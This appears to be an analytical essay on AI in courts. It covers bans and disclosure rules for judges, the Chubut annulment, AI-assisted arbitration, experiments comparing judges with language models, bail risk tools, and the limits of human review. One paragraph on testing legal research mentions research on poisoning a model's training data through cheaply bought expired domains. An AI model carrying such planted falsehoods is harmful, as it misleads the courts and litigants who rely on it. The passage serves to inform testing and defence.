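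In June 2026 the judiciary's senior rules committee sent the draft back for more work. At a meeting in October, expert panellists still struggled to separate AI-generated material from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by November officials were edging towards shelving the project. Lawyers also worried about new burdens, and the Department of Justice argued that existing rules were enough.

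A ban on judges' use of AI could be easier to write than Rule 707, because it could list forbidden acts instead of defining a technology. For example, it could forbid a judge to ask a generative system to summarise the record, analyse the dispute or write any part of the ruling. A summary that appears above her search results would fall outside the ban, since she didn't ask for it. Some cases would still be unclear, such as a request to shorten a paragraph. Courts can tolerate that if a breach usually leads to a correction, but less easily if it counts as misconduct, as it does in Gujarat. The difficulty of defining what is banned is therefore a good argument against a complete ban that extends to research, but a weak one against a ban on machine drafting.

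### Use that nobody can see

A finished ruling rarely shows how the judge produced it. A University of Chicago report on an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner mentions a federal appeals judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The public knows about this because the judge chose to disclose it. Posner expects judges to rely on AI more and more, and not always to acknowledge it.

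Software meant to recognise AI text sometimes flags human writing and sometimes misses AI writing, and a judge can make AI text harder to detect by rewriting a few sentences. A court could instead log what judges do on its own computers, but the logs would miss AI use on a phone at home, or by a spouse who passes on the findings, as one judge in the Northwestern survey described. Whoever reads the logs could also see what a judge is researching before she rules, which many judges would reasonably consider a threat to their independence.

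Opponents add that a ban could lead judges to use AI secretly, which could be more dangerous than open use. A judge who is allowed to use AI can choose a tool the court has vetted and ask her clerk to check the output, while one who breaks a ban is more likely to use a consumer chatbot and tell nobody. This argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. The Quebec judges who used such tools on their own before their court's AI pilot weren't breaking a ban, so their example shows that judges use AI without supervision, but not that bans cause it. Nobody has measured how well staff comply in the American chambers that prohibit AI.

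A ban on AI would probably influence conscientious judges even if nobody could police it. Supporters can point out that most judges already obey the rule against discussing a pending case with friends, though no one is listening in. But conscientious judges are also the ones who would have checked the AI's output most carefully, while a careless colleague who ignored the ban would be found out only by accident.

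### The conviction in Chubut

Such an accident happened in Argentina. In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in the province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for a robbery at a flat. The defence appealed, mainly over the evidence, and did not mention AI. The appeal judges noticed a stray line just above section IV of the judgment that reads, in translation, "Here is point IV, re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". On 15 October 2025 the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled the judgment and ordered a new trial (*Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*, 2025).

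In Section IV, which was central to the case, the judge rejected the defence's challenges to the security-camera footage and to an expert's comparison of that footage with the defendant and his car. The appeal judges did not know which AI assistant he had used or what he had asked it to do. The word "re-edited" suggests there was already a text, so he may have written the section himself and asked for a tidier version. Or he may have had the assistant produce the argument from the start.

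The chamber thought it likely that the judge had delegated the decision. It also treated the uncertainty about this as a defect in itself, because neither the parties nor an appeal court could trace his reasoning. He signed the text with the AI assistant's message still in it, so he plainly hadn't checked it carefully. The section also named people involved in the trial, which suggested that he had given the tool confidential information. The chamber admitted that without the leftover message it would never have discovered that he had used AI.

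Chubut's top court had issued the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) in April 2025. These rules allow AI to help with drafts, provided that a person checks the results, protects confidential data and makes the decision. The case therefore tested how a court enforces a rule that permits some AI use, which requires somebody to work out how much the AI contributed. Under a complete ban, the stray line would have been enough to prove a breach, but detecting the breach would still have depended on the same luck.

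On 13 March 2026, five months after the annulment, the province's top court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed it in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The province's code of criminal procedure allows a court to annul a judgment only for a substantial violation of a constitutional guarantee or concrete harm to a party. The court held that a judge who ignores the AI rules breaches his official duties, but that the breach does not by itself invalidate his ruling. An appeal court reviews the reasons a judge gives, and it may not demand a list of the materials he used, because his deliberation is secret. The top court sent the case to a new panel to hear the defence's original arguments, so the conviction was still open to challenge.

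Part of this is sensible. If section IV answered the defence's objections correctly, a new trial would have put the victims and witnesses through the case again because of a careless paste. An ordinary appeal could correct any errors in those answers. The requirement to show harm is harder to defend, since the defendant can't show that AI changed the outcome without information that the court says he may not have. The newspaper Río Negro's *Listo para copiar y pegar* asks how anyone can ensure that the decision is still the judge's if AI influences his reasoning. The top court says that human control must be real, critical and exercised before the ruling, but it leaves appeal courts almost no way to check this.

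The case does not show that bans are unenforceable in principle, because the top court relied on the code's narrow grounds for annulment, and legislators could add undisclosed AI drafting to them. A disclosure duty is a milder option. Giammalva Bonfigli's *Copiar y pegar* compares the Esquel annulment with the Colombian ChatGPT case, in which the judge's own disclosure let the Constitutional Court examine how he had used the tool. La Pampa, another Argentine province, now requires judges and officials to identify documents they prepare with AI, according to El Diario de La Pampa's *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Disclosure gives the defence something to raise on appeal, but a judge who fails to disclose is as hard to catch as one who breaks a ban.

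### Rules against invented law

Because AI use is hard to define and detect, some lawmakers would rather punish a harmful result that anyone can verify. New York state senator Michelle Hinchey took this approach in bill S.10741, introduced on 16 November 2026. The bill would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly rely on fabricated legal authority in a ruling. Using AI would not by itself be misconduct, so a judge could have AI write an entire order provided the authorities were real. The Post Journal headline *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) is therefore misleading, as the article's own account of the bill shows.

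The bill makes exceptions for good-faith interpretation and for immaterial errors that are easy to correct. The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would consider how many authorities were fabricated, whether they affected the outcome, what training and checking procedures applied, and whether the judge corrected the error promptly. Berg (2026) reported for Law360 that judges could face sanctions or a referral for possible impeachment. The legislature's two-year term ends on 31 December 2026, so legislators will have to reintroduce the bill if it hasn't passed by then.

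New York already treats lawyers in much the same way. Part 161 of the state's court rules, in force since June 2026, does not prohibit AI in court papers or require lawyers to disclose it. Mondaq's *New York's Part 161* explains that lawyers must independently make sure their filings contain no fabricated material. The federal committee on civil procedure also considered in October whether lawyers must certify their use of AI. According to Baker Botts, the meeting papers advised against this because the existing rule on signed filings already gives courts the tools they need.

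A New York federal case suggests that such rules work without proof that AI was involved. A lawyer, Tricia Lindsay, filed two briefs that cited cases that didn't exist. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein ordered her to describe in detail how she had drafted them, and she replied with generalities about her usual process. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reproduces part of his ruling. He fined her $2,500 without ever learning where the citations came from. He counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the case at the cited location had nothing to do with her point. He didn't count wrong page numbers or real cases whose holdings she had completely misdescribed.

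That definition is easy to apply because it is so narrow, and a judicial misconduct rule built on it would be just as narrow. It would not have covered the judge in Esquel unless section IV contained invented law. Nor would it cover a judge who signed an AI's analysis without reading the depositions, or who was swayed by an AI draft she would otherwise have rejected. Rules against fabrication deserve support because they address the errors that embarrass courts most, but they offer little to people who want AI-free rulings for the sake of independent judgment.

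### Caseloads and AI-written filings

Opponents of a ban also argue that there are too many cases for people to decide unaided. India's National Judicial Data Grid, the official database of court cases, showed about 48 million cases pending in the district and subordinate courts in December 2025, and more than 6 million in the high courts. That fits the former chief justice's estimate of 2,200 cases per district judge. If each case took ten hours, a judge working 1,600 hours a year would need almost 14 years to clear them, even with no new cases. This overstates the work, because many cases will settle or end without a full hearing, but the backlog would still be unmanageable.

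In the first half of 2026, administrative courts in the Argentine province of Río Negro produced 3,461 of their 4,373 decisions with AI assistance, according to BarilocheOpina's *el 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026). Judges remain responsible for the final decision. The figures do not measure how much the tool contributed to each ruling or how much time it saved, but a ban on this assistance would force the courts to change how they handle nearly four in five cases.

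AI also adds to the caseload. Shlomo Klapper, the founder of Learned Hand, told the Los Angeles Times that chatbots are leading more people to file civil cases without a lawyer, which he compared to a tsunami. He sells a product meant to address the problem, so his claim needs support from filing statistics. The extra work from bad filings is better documented. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* cites a database that had logged over 1,394 court cases around the world with AI-invented material in the filings. Someone at the court has to look for each missing authority. In the Lindsay case, the judge also had to demand an explanation, read it and write a ruling on sanctions, none of which helped resolve the parties' dispute.

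A ban on judges' use of AI would not bind the people who file cases. They could use AI to produce a 40-page motion in minutes, and the judge would have to read it without AI. Courts have other defences, such as page limits and penalties for frivolous filings. These work fairly well against lawyers, but penalties are harsh on a tenant who has no lawyer and believed what a chatbot told her.

### Which delays AI could shorten

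AI can most directly shorten the time a case waits for somebody to read, research or write. Klapper, a former law clerk, recalls cases that waited almost a year before he could find five free hours for the motions. A tool that cut those five hours to two might have saved the parties months.

Many cases wait for other reasons. Indian court staff often record that a case is delayed because a lawyer is unavailable, a witness is missing or the accused has absconded. Roughly a fifth of India's district judge posts were vacant in 2025. In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice counted about 78,000 open cases in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, at the end of June 2025. Juries there decide guilt without writing reasons, so a drafting tool would do little for a defendant waiting for a trial date, who needs a courtroom, a judge and barristers to be free on the same day.

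Los Angeles has a shortage of certified court reporters, and a state law bars electronic recording in many cases, so hearings about child custody or domestic violence routinely end without a transcript. A parent may then be unable to appeal effectively. Speech-to-text software could help if the law allowed it. A requirement of AI-free rulings wouldn't prevent its use, because the requirement covers research, analysis and drafting, not the recording of testimony.

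Faster drafting can still reduce some of these other delays indirectly, because the same judge hears trials and writes rulings. Suppose she works 1,600 hours a year and decides 160 cases, spending 10 hours on each. If AI saves two hours a case, she can decide 200. But suppose AI also makes it easier to sue, and new cases rise from 180 a year to 220. More people receive a ruling, which matters, but her backlog still grows by 20 cases a year, as it did before she had the tool. And if she spends the freed hours waiting for witnesses, she won't reach 200.

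Appointing more judges would be a better way to reduce backlogs than using AI, because it would help with trials as well as paperwork and carry none of AI's risks. But it is slow and expensive, and India's governments have left posts empty for decades. A ban on AI would not fill those posts, so litigants would face longer delays until more judges were appointed. The ban would add a lot of delay in an administrative court that mostly issues written decisions in similar cases, but little in a criminal court that is waiting for juries and barristers.

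Courts that depend only on people also produce uneven results. In an experiment Posner described, human judges who had to choose which jurisdiction's law applied reached inconsistent outcomes on the same facts. A rule requiring human judges preserves this inconsistency, however their accuracy compares with AI's. Some of it is worth keeping because disagreements between judges give appeal courts questions to settle, though that may not console a litigant who lost because of which judge was assigned to her case.

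### Letting AI decide

The American law professor Eugene Volokh went further in a 2019 article, "Chief Justice Robots". He argues that a court has no good reason to refuse a machine interpreter that translates testimony as well as a human, then extends the argument to software that drafts briefs and software that does a law clerk's work. In each case he asks how good the work is, not what mental process produced it, and he sees no reason to apply a different test to software that decides cases.

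Volokh's test for an AI judge is named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. The AI and a group of human judges write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of evaluators compares them. If the AI's opinions are at least as persuasive as an average judge's, Volokh would accept it as a judge. He relies on persuasion because hard cases have no established correct answers to check the opinions against.

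This makes the test practical, but a system that excelled at writing plausible opinions might pass even if it misread the evidence, unless the evaluators knew the record well. Posner also objects that the reasons an AI system gives may not be what produced its decision. Volokh's supporters can reply that human opinions have the same defect, and Posner agrees that judges' public justifications differ from how they decide. He still prefers people when a case is evenly balanced, and wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". His preference rests on who should answer for a choice the law leaves open, which comparing written opinions can't measure.

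Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai reach a more limited conclusion in their 2022 article "Algorithm vs. Algorithm", which covers government decisions generally. They argue that officials should ask whether a digital system would do better than the people who now do the job. They regard human decision-making as a kind of algorithm too, with faults that include fatigue, poor memory, prejudice and groupthink. In their view, critics who point to the faults of software are therefore comparing it with an ideal that no court achieves.

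They recommend that officials proceed case by case rather than automate everywhere, and first check that the conditions for successful machine learning exist. Officials need a clearly defined goal and enough relevant data, and then evidence that the system improves on current practice. Claims for delayed flights could meet these conditions, since the law fixes the compensation and courts have decided thousands of such claims. The age discrimination motion probably couldn't, because lawyers disagree about what a reasonable jury could find, and past rulings show what judges decided but not whether they were right.

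Comparing software with the people it would replace is fair when the dispute is about accuracy or speed. But a better error rate doesn't answer someone who believes that equals owe each other judgment by an equal. Coglianese and Lai offer a strong reason not to assume that human rulings are better. A state that wanted to make AI rulings compulsory would also have to justify giving a machine authority over people.

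### AI arbitration and consent

One argument against requiring human-only rulings is that the parties to an arbitration can agree to the process. Posner thinks AI may spread in private dispute resolution before it does in courts. He mentions a platform that the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that administers arbitrations, launched in November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without a hearing.

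Both parties must opt in. They then submit their claims and evidence, and the system summarises each side's position. The parties check the summary and can correct any errors. The system then analyses the claims and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it.

The AAA calls this system an "AI arbitrator", but a person makes the final decision and issues the award, so the ruling is AI-assisted. Having the parties check the summary is a useful safeguard that court pilots could copy. If the summary left out the "fresh energy" remark, the employee's lawyer would have every reason to notice. The last step is weaker because the human arbitrator has a complete draft before she writes anything. If the AAA pays her for only an hour or two of review, her review may add little, whatever her formal powers.

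A ban is harder to justify in arbitration than in court because the parties consent. Two building firms with experienced lawyers may prefer a cheap, quick award to a perfect one, and few people outside the dispute are affected. Requiring an AI-free ruling would override a choice that both sides understood. Defenders of the ban could point out that courts enforce arbitral awards, which gives the public an interest in how arbitrators make them. That interest supports minimum standards, but it is hard to see why it would require more than the parties themselves want.

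The argument is much weaker when one side drafts the contract and the other has to sign it. The woman in the example might have accepted an arbitration clause with the rest of her paperwork on her first day at work. If the clause also allowed AI to draft the award, her signature would be weak evidence of what she wanted. Asking her again after the dispute arose, and offering her, at no extra cost, an arbitrator who doesn't use AI, would give her a real choice.

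John LaPaglia lost an arbitration over consumer claims against Valve, the company behind the Steam video game store. In April 2025 he asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging in *LaPaglia v. Valve* that the arbitrator had relied on ChatGPT to write it without asking anyone. According to his petition, the arbitrator had told the parties about using ChatGPT for a short article on another subject, then issued the 29-page award about two weeks after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. LaPaglia also alleges that the award includes facts that were untrue or that nobody had presented at the hearing.

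These are allegations by the losing side, and they are thin evidence of AI use. An arbitrator can write 29 pages in two weeks, and people get facts wrong without AI. LaPaglia's lawyers even had ChatGPT assess a passage from the award, although chatbots cannot reliably recognise AI-written text. The legal argument is stronger than the proof. LaPaglia claims that the arbitrator exceeded his powers because the parties had agreed to a decision by a person, not to his handing the work to a machine. If a court accepted that argument, drafting an award with AI would be a breach unless the parties had consented to it.

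## Whether judges or AI systems rule better

Coglianese and Lai advise officials to compare software with the people who now do the job, which assumes that someone can tell which does it better. Sometimes that is possible, as when a judge releases a defendant before trial and court records show whether he returned to court. But if a judge decides that no reasonable jury could find age discrimination, nothing that happens afterwards will show whether she was right. An appeal court may reverse her, but this proves only that other judges disagreed, and many losing parties never appeal.

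People also use "better" to mean more accurate, more consistent or better reasoned. A ruling is accurate if it matches an answer that others can establish independently, such as the day a deadline expired. A court is consistent if it treats like cases alike, even if it decides all of them wrongly, so a system that is more consistent than judges may be no more accurate. A ruling is well reasoned if its reasons support the result and, most people would add, actually led to it.

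### The war crimes appeal

The best-known comparison of judges and AI on a legal question reuses a case from an earlier experiment with real judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), 31 American federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one. The researchers also varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with a weak precedent.

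In a survey, law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. Instead, the precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. With 15 or 16 judges per defendant, that is a difference of about seven votes, so the true size of the effect is uncertain. The finding about precedent has more support, because *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) again found no effect of precedent when 299 judges from seven countries decided a similar appeal.

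In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the same war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The model followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), 91 students from elite American law schools also followed the law rather than sympathy. They read the documents in a different pattern from the judges and wrote different reasons.

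Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another attempt, told it to consider sympathy. The model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) concludes that this tendency is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture. The AI model Claude wrote that summary, and Posner and Saran lightly edited it. Failed prompts can't establish its conclusion, because a developer might train the same architecture to weigh sympathy heavily, and the experiment tested only one model.

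### The car accident

Posner and Saran's other experiment involves a more ordinary dispute, about which state's law applies when people from one state have an accident and sue in another. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide such a case. Each judge imagined sitting in Wyoming or South Dakota and had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. The researchers also varied which side was more sympathetic.

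One of the two imagined courts applied a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs, so the judge only had to know where the cars collided. The other applied a standard, under which the judge had to weigh several connections, such as where the parties live, to find the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute.

Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. Their 2021 draft reports that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. Spamann and Klerman (2023) add that judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident anyway. Klerman also found some evidence of a similar leaning towards plaintiffs in real vehicle accident cases, in both state and federal courts,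 according to the blog post *New Paper on Bias in Choice of Law*.

However, the judges in the car accident experiment showed no sign of being swayed by sympathy, so it is risky to conclude from the war crimes appeal that judges generally favour people they like. A war crime may arouse feelings that a collision doesn't, or chance may have exaggerated the earlier result. Still, both experiments suggest that legal rules influence judges less than lawyers tend to assume.

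The University of Chicago reported that the AI models Posner tested on the choice-of-law problem made no mistakes in applying the governing law, while the judges occasionally made factual or legal errors. *Silicon Formalism*, the paper behind this claim, covers newer models than the war crimes test. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct outcome under every condition, but some other models did not.

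Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error. This is fair under the fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident governs, since a judge who applies Nebraska law to a crash in Kansas has made a mistake. But they concede that a departure under the standard may be a legitimate use of the judge's discretion. The perfect score is therefore impressive where courts apply the fixed rule but harder to interpret where they apply the standard.

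Two other factors may also have inflated the models' score. The experiment was public well before GPT-5 was trained, so the model could have learned from discussions of it. Asking one model the same question many times is also more like asking one judge many times than asking 61 different judges, so its answers should vary less.

### Formalists and realists

Even if GPT-4o follows precedent where judges follow their sympathies, whether that makes it a better judge depends on one's view of judging. Formalists believe judges should apply legal rules strictly and ignore anything the rules make irrelevant. Realists believe rules never fully explain judges' decisions, because experience, fairness and sympathy also influence them. Many realists also think this influence improves the law.

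A formalist would see the AI's behaviour in the war crimes appeal as a clear merit, because how likeable a defendant seems may depend on his lawyer's skill, and two people who did the same thing should get the same ruling. A realist would see it as a defect, because the people who write a rule can't foresee every case. A judge who notices that the rule would produce a terrible result can look for a way around it, but a system that treats everything outside the rule as irrelevant will apply it anyway.

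Posner and Saran lean towards realism. In a passage that Norton and Rapoport (2025) quote, they write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength". They also argue that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, so unless students are better judges than professionals, the model must be a worse one. This doesn't follow, because experience can also teach bad habits. Experienced judges may be better than students at running a trial or assessing a witness but worse at ignoring a defendant's charm.

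A better objection to the judges' behaviour is that their written reasons in the war crimes appeal never mentioned the defendant's character. The judges instead discussed the precedent, which had no detectable effect on the outcome, and other legal and policy considerations. If a judge writes that a rule is too harsh in a particular case, the losing side can challenge that reasoning on appeal, which it can't do if she leaves the reason out. Posner wants people to decide close cases so that others can argue about the choice, but these judges' opinions gave readers little to argue with.

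AI-written reasons may be no more revealing than a judge's. Posner thinks the models' rulings are formalist partly because the models learned from the "official story" of law, meaning the formal reasoning in published opinions, without access to the motives and institutional pressures behind it. If so, a model's opinion may look sounder than a judge's only because it imitates the part of judging that judges choose to publish.

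Cynthia Norton, the chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri, describes an approach to judging that falls between the two views. She says that if the law compels a result she thinks will create a bad precedent, she will "hold my nose and do it". But she may rule from the bench rather than publish an opinion, add a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider, or warn the lawyers beforehand that they would do better to settle. In an experiment that recorded only who won, she would look like a pure formalist, because the data would leave out most of these choices.

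### Predicting who will miss court

For bail, researchers come closer to being able to check whether decisions were right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores and similar tools in pre-trial, sentencing and parole decisions. They ask separately how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens when a judge receives its advice. A tool could predict quite well but still do worse than judges, or it could predict better than judges who then ignore it.

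Existing tools have some predictive power. The usual measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to miss court or reoffend than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pre-trial tools, including COMPAS. A tool that scores 0.7 ranks such a pair in the wrong order three times in ten.

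Judges don't assign scores, so researchers have to infer judges' predictions from their decisions. This is risky, because a judge may send a low-risk offender to prison as punishment for a serious crime. Researchers also never learn what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose two men have the same age, charge and record. The judge releases one, who comes back to court, and jails the other after hearing in court that he plans to leave the country. If a researcher assumes that the second man would have behaved like the first, an algorithm that recommends releasing both will seem more accurate than the judge, even though it lacked the information about the second man's plans.

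Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with both problems in a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City. They chose bail because the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be rearrested, which left less room for other motives. They then used the courts' random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency.

Suppose two judges each get 100 broadly similar defendants, and the strict one releases 70 while the lenient one releases 85. The lenient judge has released about 15 people of the kind the strict judge would have jailed, and researchers can learn from court records how they behaved. They have no such records for the 15 whom even the lenient judge jailed. For defendants like these, Kleinberg and colleagues could only try out different assumptions about how they would have behaved if released.

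In one simulation, a machine-learning algorithm that chose whom to release could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. The algorithm achieved these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

The study also found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, often releasing high-risk people who faced a minor charge and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Strict judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next riskiest. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves, perhaps because it copied their general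 approach without the distractions of each hearing.

These are simulated results for a research algorithm, and comparisons with other tools have gone differently. A 2025 study by Ben-Michael and colleagues, described in the review, compared judges with the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on nine factors. The tool made more mistakes than the judges about who would reoffend, and its cash bail recommendations were needlessly harsh. Using Kleinberg's data with weaker assumptions, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Outcomes improved when an algorithm took over the decisions where those errors occur, but the results of replacing every human decision were ambiguous and depended on policy preferences.

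Laboratory studies are mixed too. In some, members of the public matched the algorithm, but in one well-known experiment the participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Participants without this feedback did considerably worse, and bail judges rarely get it so promptly. These experiments also gave people a short list of relevant facts, whereas a judge has to find them among police reports, lawyers' arguments and a defendant's manner in court.

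Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparing algorithms with people is hard and has produced mixed results. This seems right, though the results are mixed partly because the tools differ, since a nine-factor points system is easier to beat than a machine-learning model. They chose their studies through targeted searches rather than an exhaustive one, and most of the research is American. They also left out document generation and fully automated adjudication, so their conclusions don't carry over to a tool such as Learned Hand.

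Outcome records can't fully settle whether judges or AI systems decide better. Rearrests depend partly on where the police patrol, and many crimes go unreported, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of missed court dates. Even with perfect records, somebody must choose how much risk justifies jail. A strict judge and a lenient one can predict equally well and still rule differently, because the strict judge accepts jailing more harmless people to avoid releasing dangerous ones.

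Fairness involves a similar choice, between equal error rates across groups and a "high risk" label that is equally reliable in each. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in one group would reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, a tool flags 80% of future reoffenders as high risk and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. It flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 40 would reoffend, and 32 in the second, of whom 16 would. The label is therefore right 80% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, even though the error rates are equal. No imperfect tool can equalise both the error rates and the label's reliability unless the groups reoffend at the same rate. The same limit applies to judges, but it is harder to see in their decisions.

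### How much judges differ

Judges also disagree with one another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases in which judges' decisions varied enormously even though courts had assigned the cases at random. Some judges consider far fewer factors than they claim to. In one experiment on British bail decisions, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of the participants. American federal courts list up to thirteen factors for deciding whether consumers would confuse two trademarks, but their rulings appear to depend on two.

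In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Manchanda, Chen and colleagues looked for such rules in 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Twenty-one magistrates had decided whether to recommend release on a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, or on a bond secured with money. The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and earlier warrants.

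For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a decision tree reproduced at least 85% of the decisions. But the researchers had first removed about 18% of all cases because no good tree could predict them, so the remaining decisions look more orderly than a full caseload. They examined 100 of the removed cases by hand and found that each was hard to predict because of a form error, a charge in another county, or a detail missing from the data. In one pair of family assaults with the same legal classification, the magistrate granted a personal bond for the less violent attack and refused it for the other.

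Those removed cases are some of the best evidence for keeping people involved. A bail algorithm using the same database would have treated the two assaults alike. The cases show that the magistrates had facts the database lacked, but not that they weighed those facts correctly.

The magistrates' rules also differed. The researchers tested consistency by matching similar cases and comparing the outcomes. A single magistrate ruled the same way in similar cases about 76% of the time, though most magistrates fell between 60% and 80%. Two magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which Manchanda and colleagues call close to random guessing. Their models of one pair of magistrates gave opposite predictions in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger.

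Magistrates granted personal bonds in only 17.5% of the cases, so two magistrates who each granted them at random at that rate would have agreed about 71% of the time, mostly because both refused. An agreement rate of 55% therefore suggests that some magistrates grant bonds much more readily than others, unless the matched cases were more evenly split between grants and refusals than the full set. The 76% rate at which magistrates agreed with themselves is only slightly higher than the 71% expected by chance. Two matched cases may also differ in how violent the crime was, which would give a magistrate a good reason to treat them differently.

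The study by Manchanda and colleagues gives defendants reason to worry about which magistrate they get. Using the same algorithm for everyone would remove that luck, but it might apply a bad rule to every defendant. Race ranked among the 15 most important predictors for 12 of the 21 magistrates. This doesn't prove that race caused their decisions, but it shows why consistently copying their habits would be a poor goal for an algorithm. The researchers had no data on whether released defendants came back, so they can't say which magistrate's rule was best, and they don't argue for replacing any of the magistrates. They want people available to correct wrong data and deal with unusual circumstances.

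### Testing legal research

Most judges who use AI use it to find and summarise law, where accuracy is easier to check than in a contested ruling. Much of the debate still relies on early tests of general-purpose chatbots. *Large Legal Fictions*, one of these tests, examined how often models invented law and how that varied by court, place and period. Those models are long out of date, so their error rates can't be used to judge a current tool, particularly one that searches a legal database before answering. The breakdown by court and period is still worth copying, because a tool with a low average error rate might be unreliable on the recent decisions of one state's courts.

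A tool that cites only real cases can still miss the one that binds the judge, so counting invented citations isn't enough. A useful test would have lawyers agree beforehand on which authorities matter, then count those the tool missed or misdescribed, along with any citations it invented.

The test should also vary the wording of the question. Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, rephrased each one 2,000 times, and got differing answers. His results may not apply to other models, but a model that answers one wording with perfect consistency, as in the choice-of-law experiment, could still change its answer when the question is rephrased. The order of evidence can also influence people, including judges, and Wills has adapted a task from research on humans to test GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 for that bias in simplified criminal cases.

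Testing an AI model with ordinary questions might not reveal deliberate tampering. At an event covered in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges*, a speaker cited research by Google computer scientists on how someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data by buying expired web domains for as little as $60. A tool trained on that data could pass a general accuracy test and still repeat the planted falsehood.

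### From paper cases to hearings

The experiments with legal questions cover one war crimes appeal and one choice-of-law dispute, both on paper, with the relevant material already assembled. The studies of risk cover decisions that depend mostly on a prediction. No AI system in these experiments or studies had to decide whether a witness was lying, work out a fair sum for pain and suffering, or choose where a child should live.

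The age discrimination motion lies in between. The judge decides it from written filings, but "no reasonable jury" is a standard rather than a fixed rule, and nobody has condensed the hundreds of pages of evidence. A researcher could give the full file to nine experienced judges, have each rule alone, and see whether an AI system disagreed with them more often than they disagreed with one another. If the judges split five to four, neither answer would count as an error. If all nine found that the "fresh energy" remark had to go to a jury and the system's ruling didn't mention it, that would be strong evidence of a mistake.

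This method would be much harder to use for live hearings, where the judge can ask questions and the answers change what she needs to know. Norton says she has been surprised by how often she expected to rule one way and then ruled the other after hearing the evidence and arguments. To compare an AI system with her fairly, researchers would have to let it question the witnesses too.

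## Whether human review catches AI errors

A tool that rules worse than judges could still be safe to use if the judges reviewing its drafts caught its mistakes. Almost every law and court policy that permits AI assistance relies on judges to do this, usually without specifying how many mistakes they would have to catch.

### What a reviewer needs

An override helps only if the reviewer can tell when to use it, and checking takes time. Suppose the judge in the age discrimination case gets ten summary judgment motions a month, each with a machine draft and 400 pages of exhibits. At two minutes a page, she would need more than 13 hours to read the exhibits for one motion. All ten would take about 133 hours, which is her entire month if she works 1,600 hours a year. If the court allows her two hours a motion because the tool is supposed to save time, she can review the draft but can't read most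 of the exhibits she needs to check it against.

She also needs information that doesn't come from the tool. If she reads only the draft and the passages it cites, she won't notice that the draft leaves out the manager's "fresh energy" remark. If the employee's lawyer gave her a one-page list of the key evidence, she would spot the omission in a minute.

Most judges have the authority to reject an AI draft. A hearing officer may have less authority in practice if a manager counts how often she departs from the software and asks her to explain.

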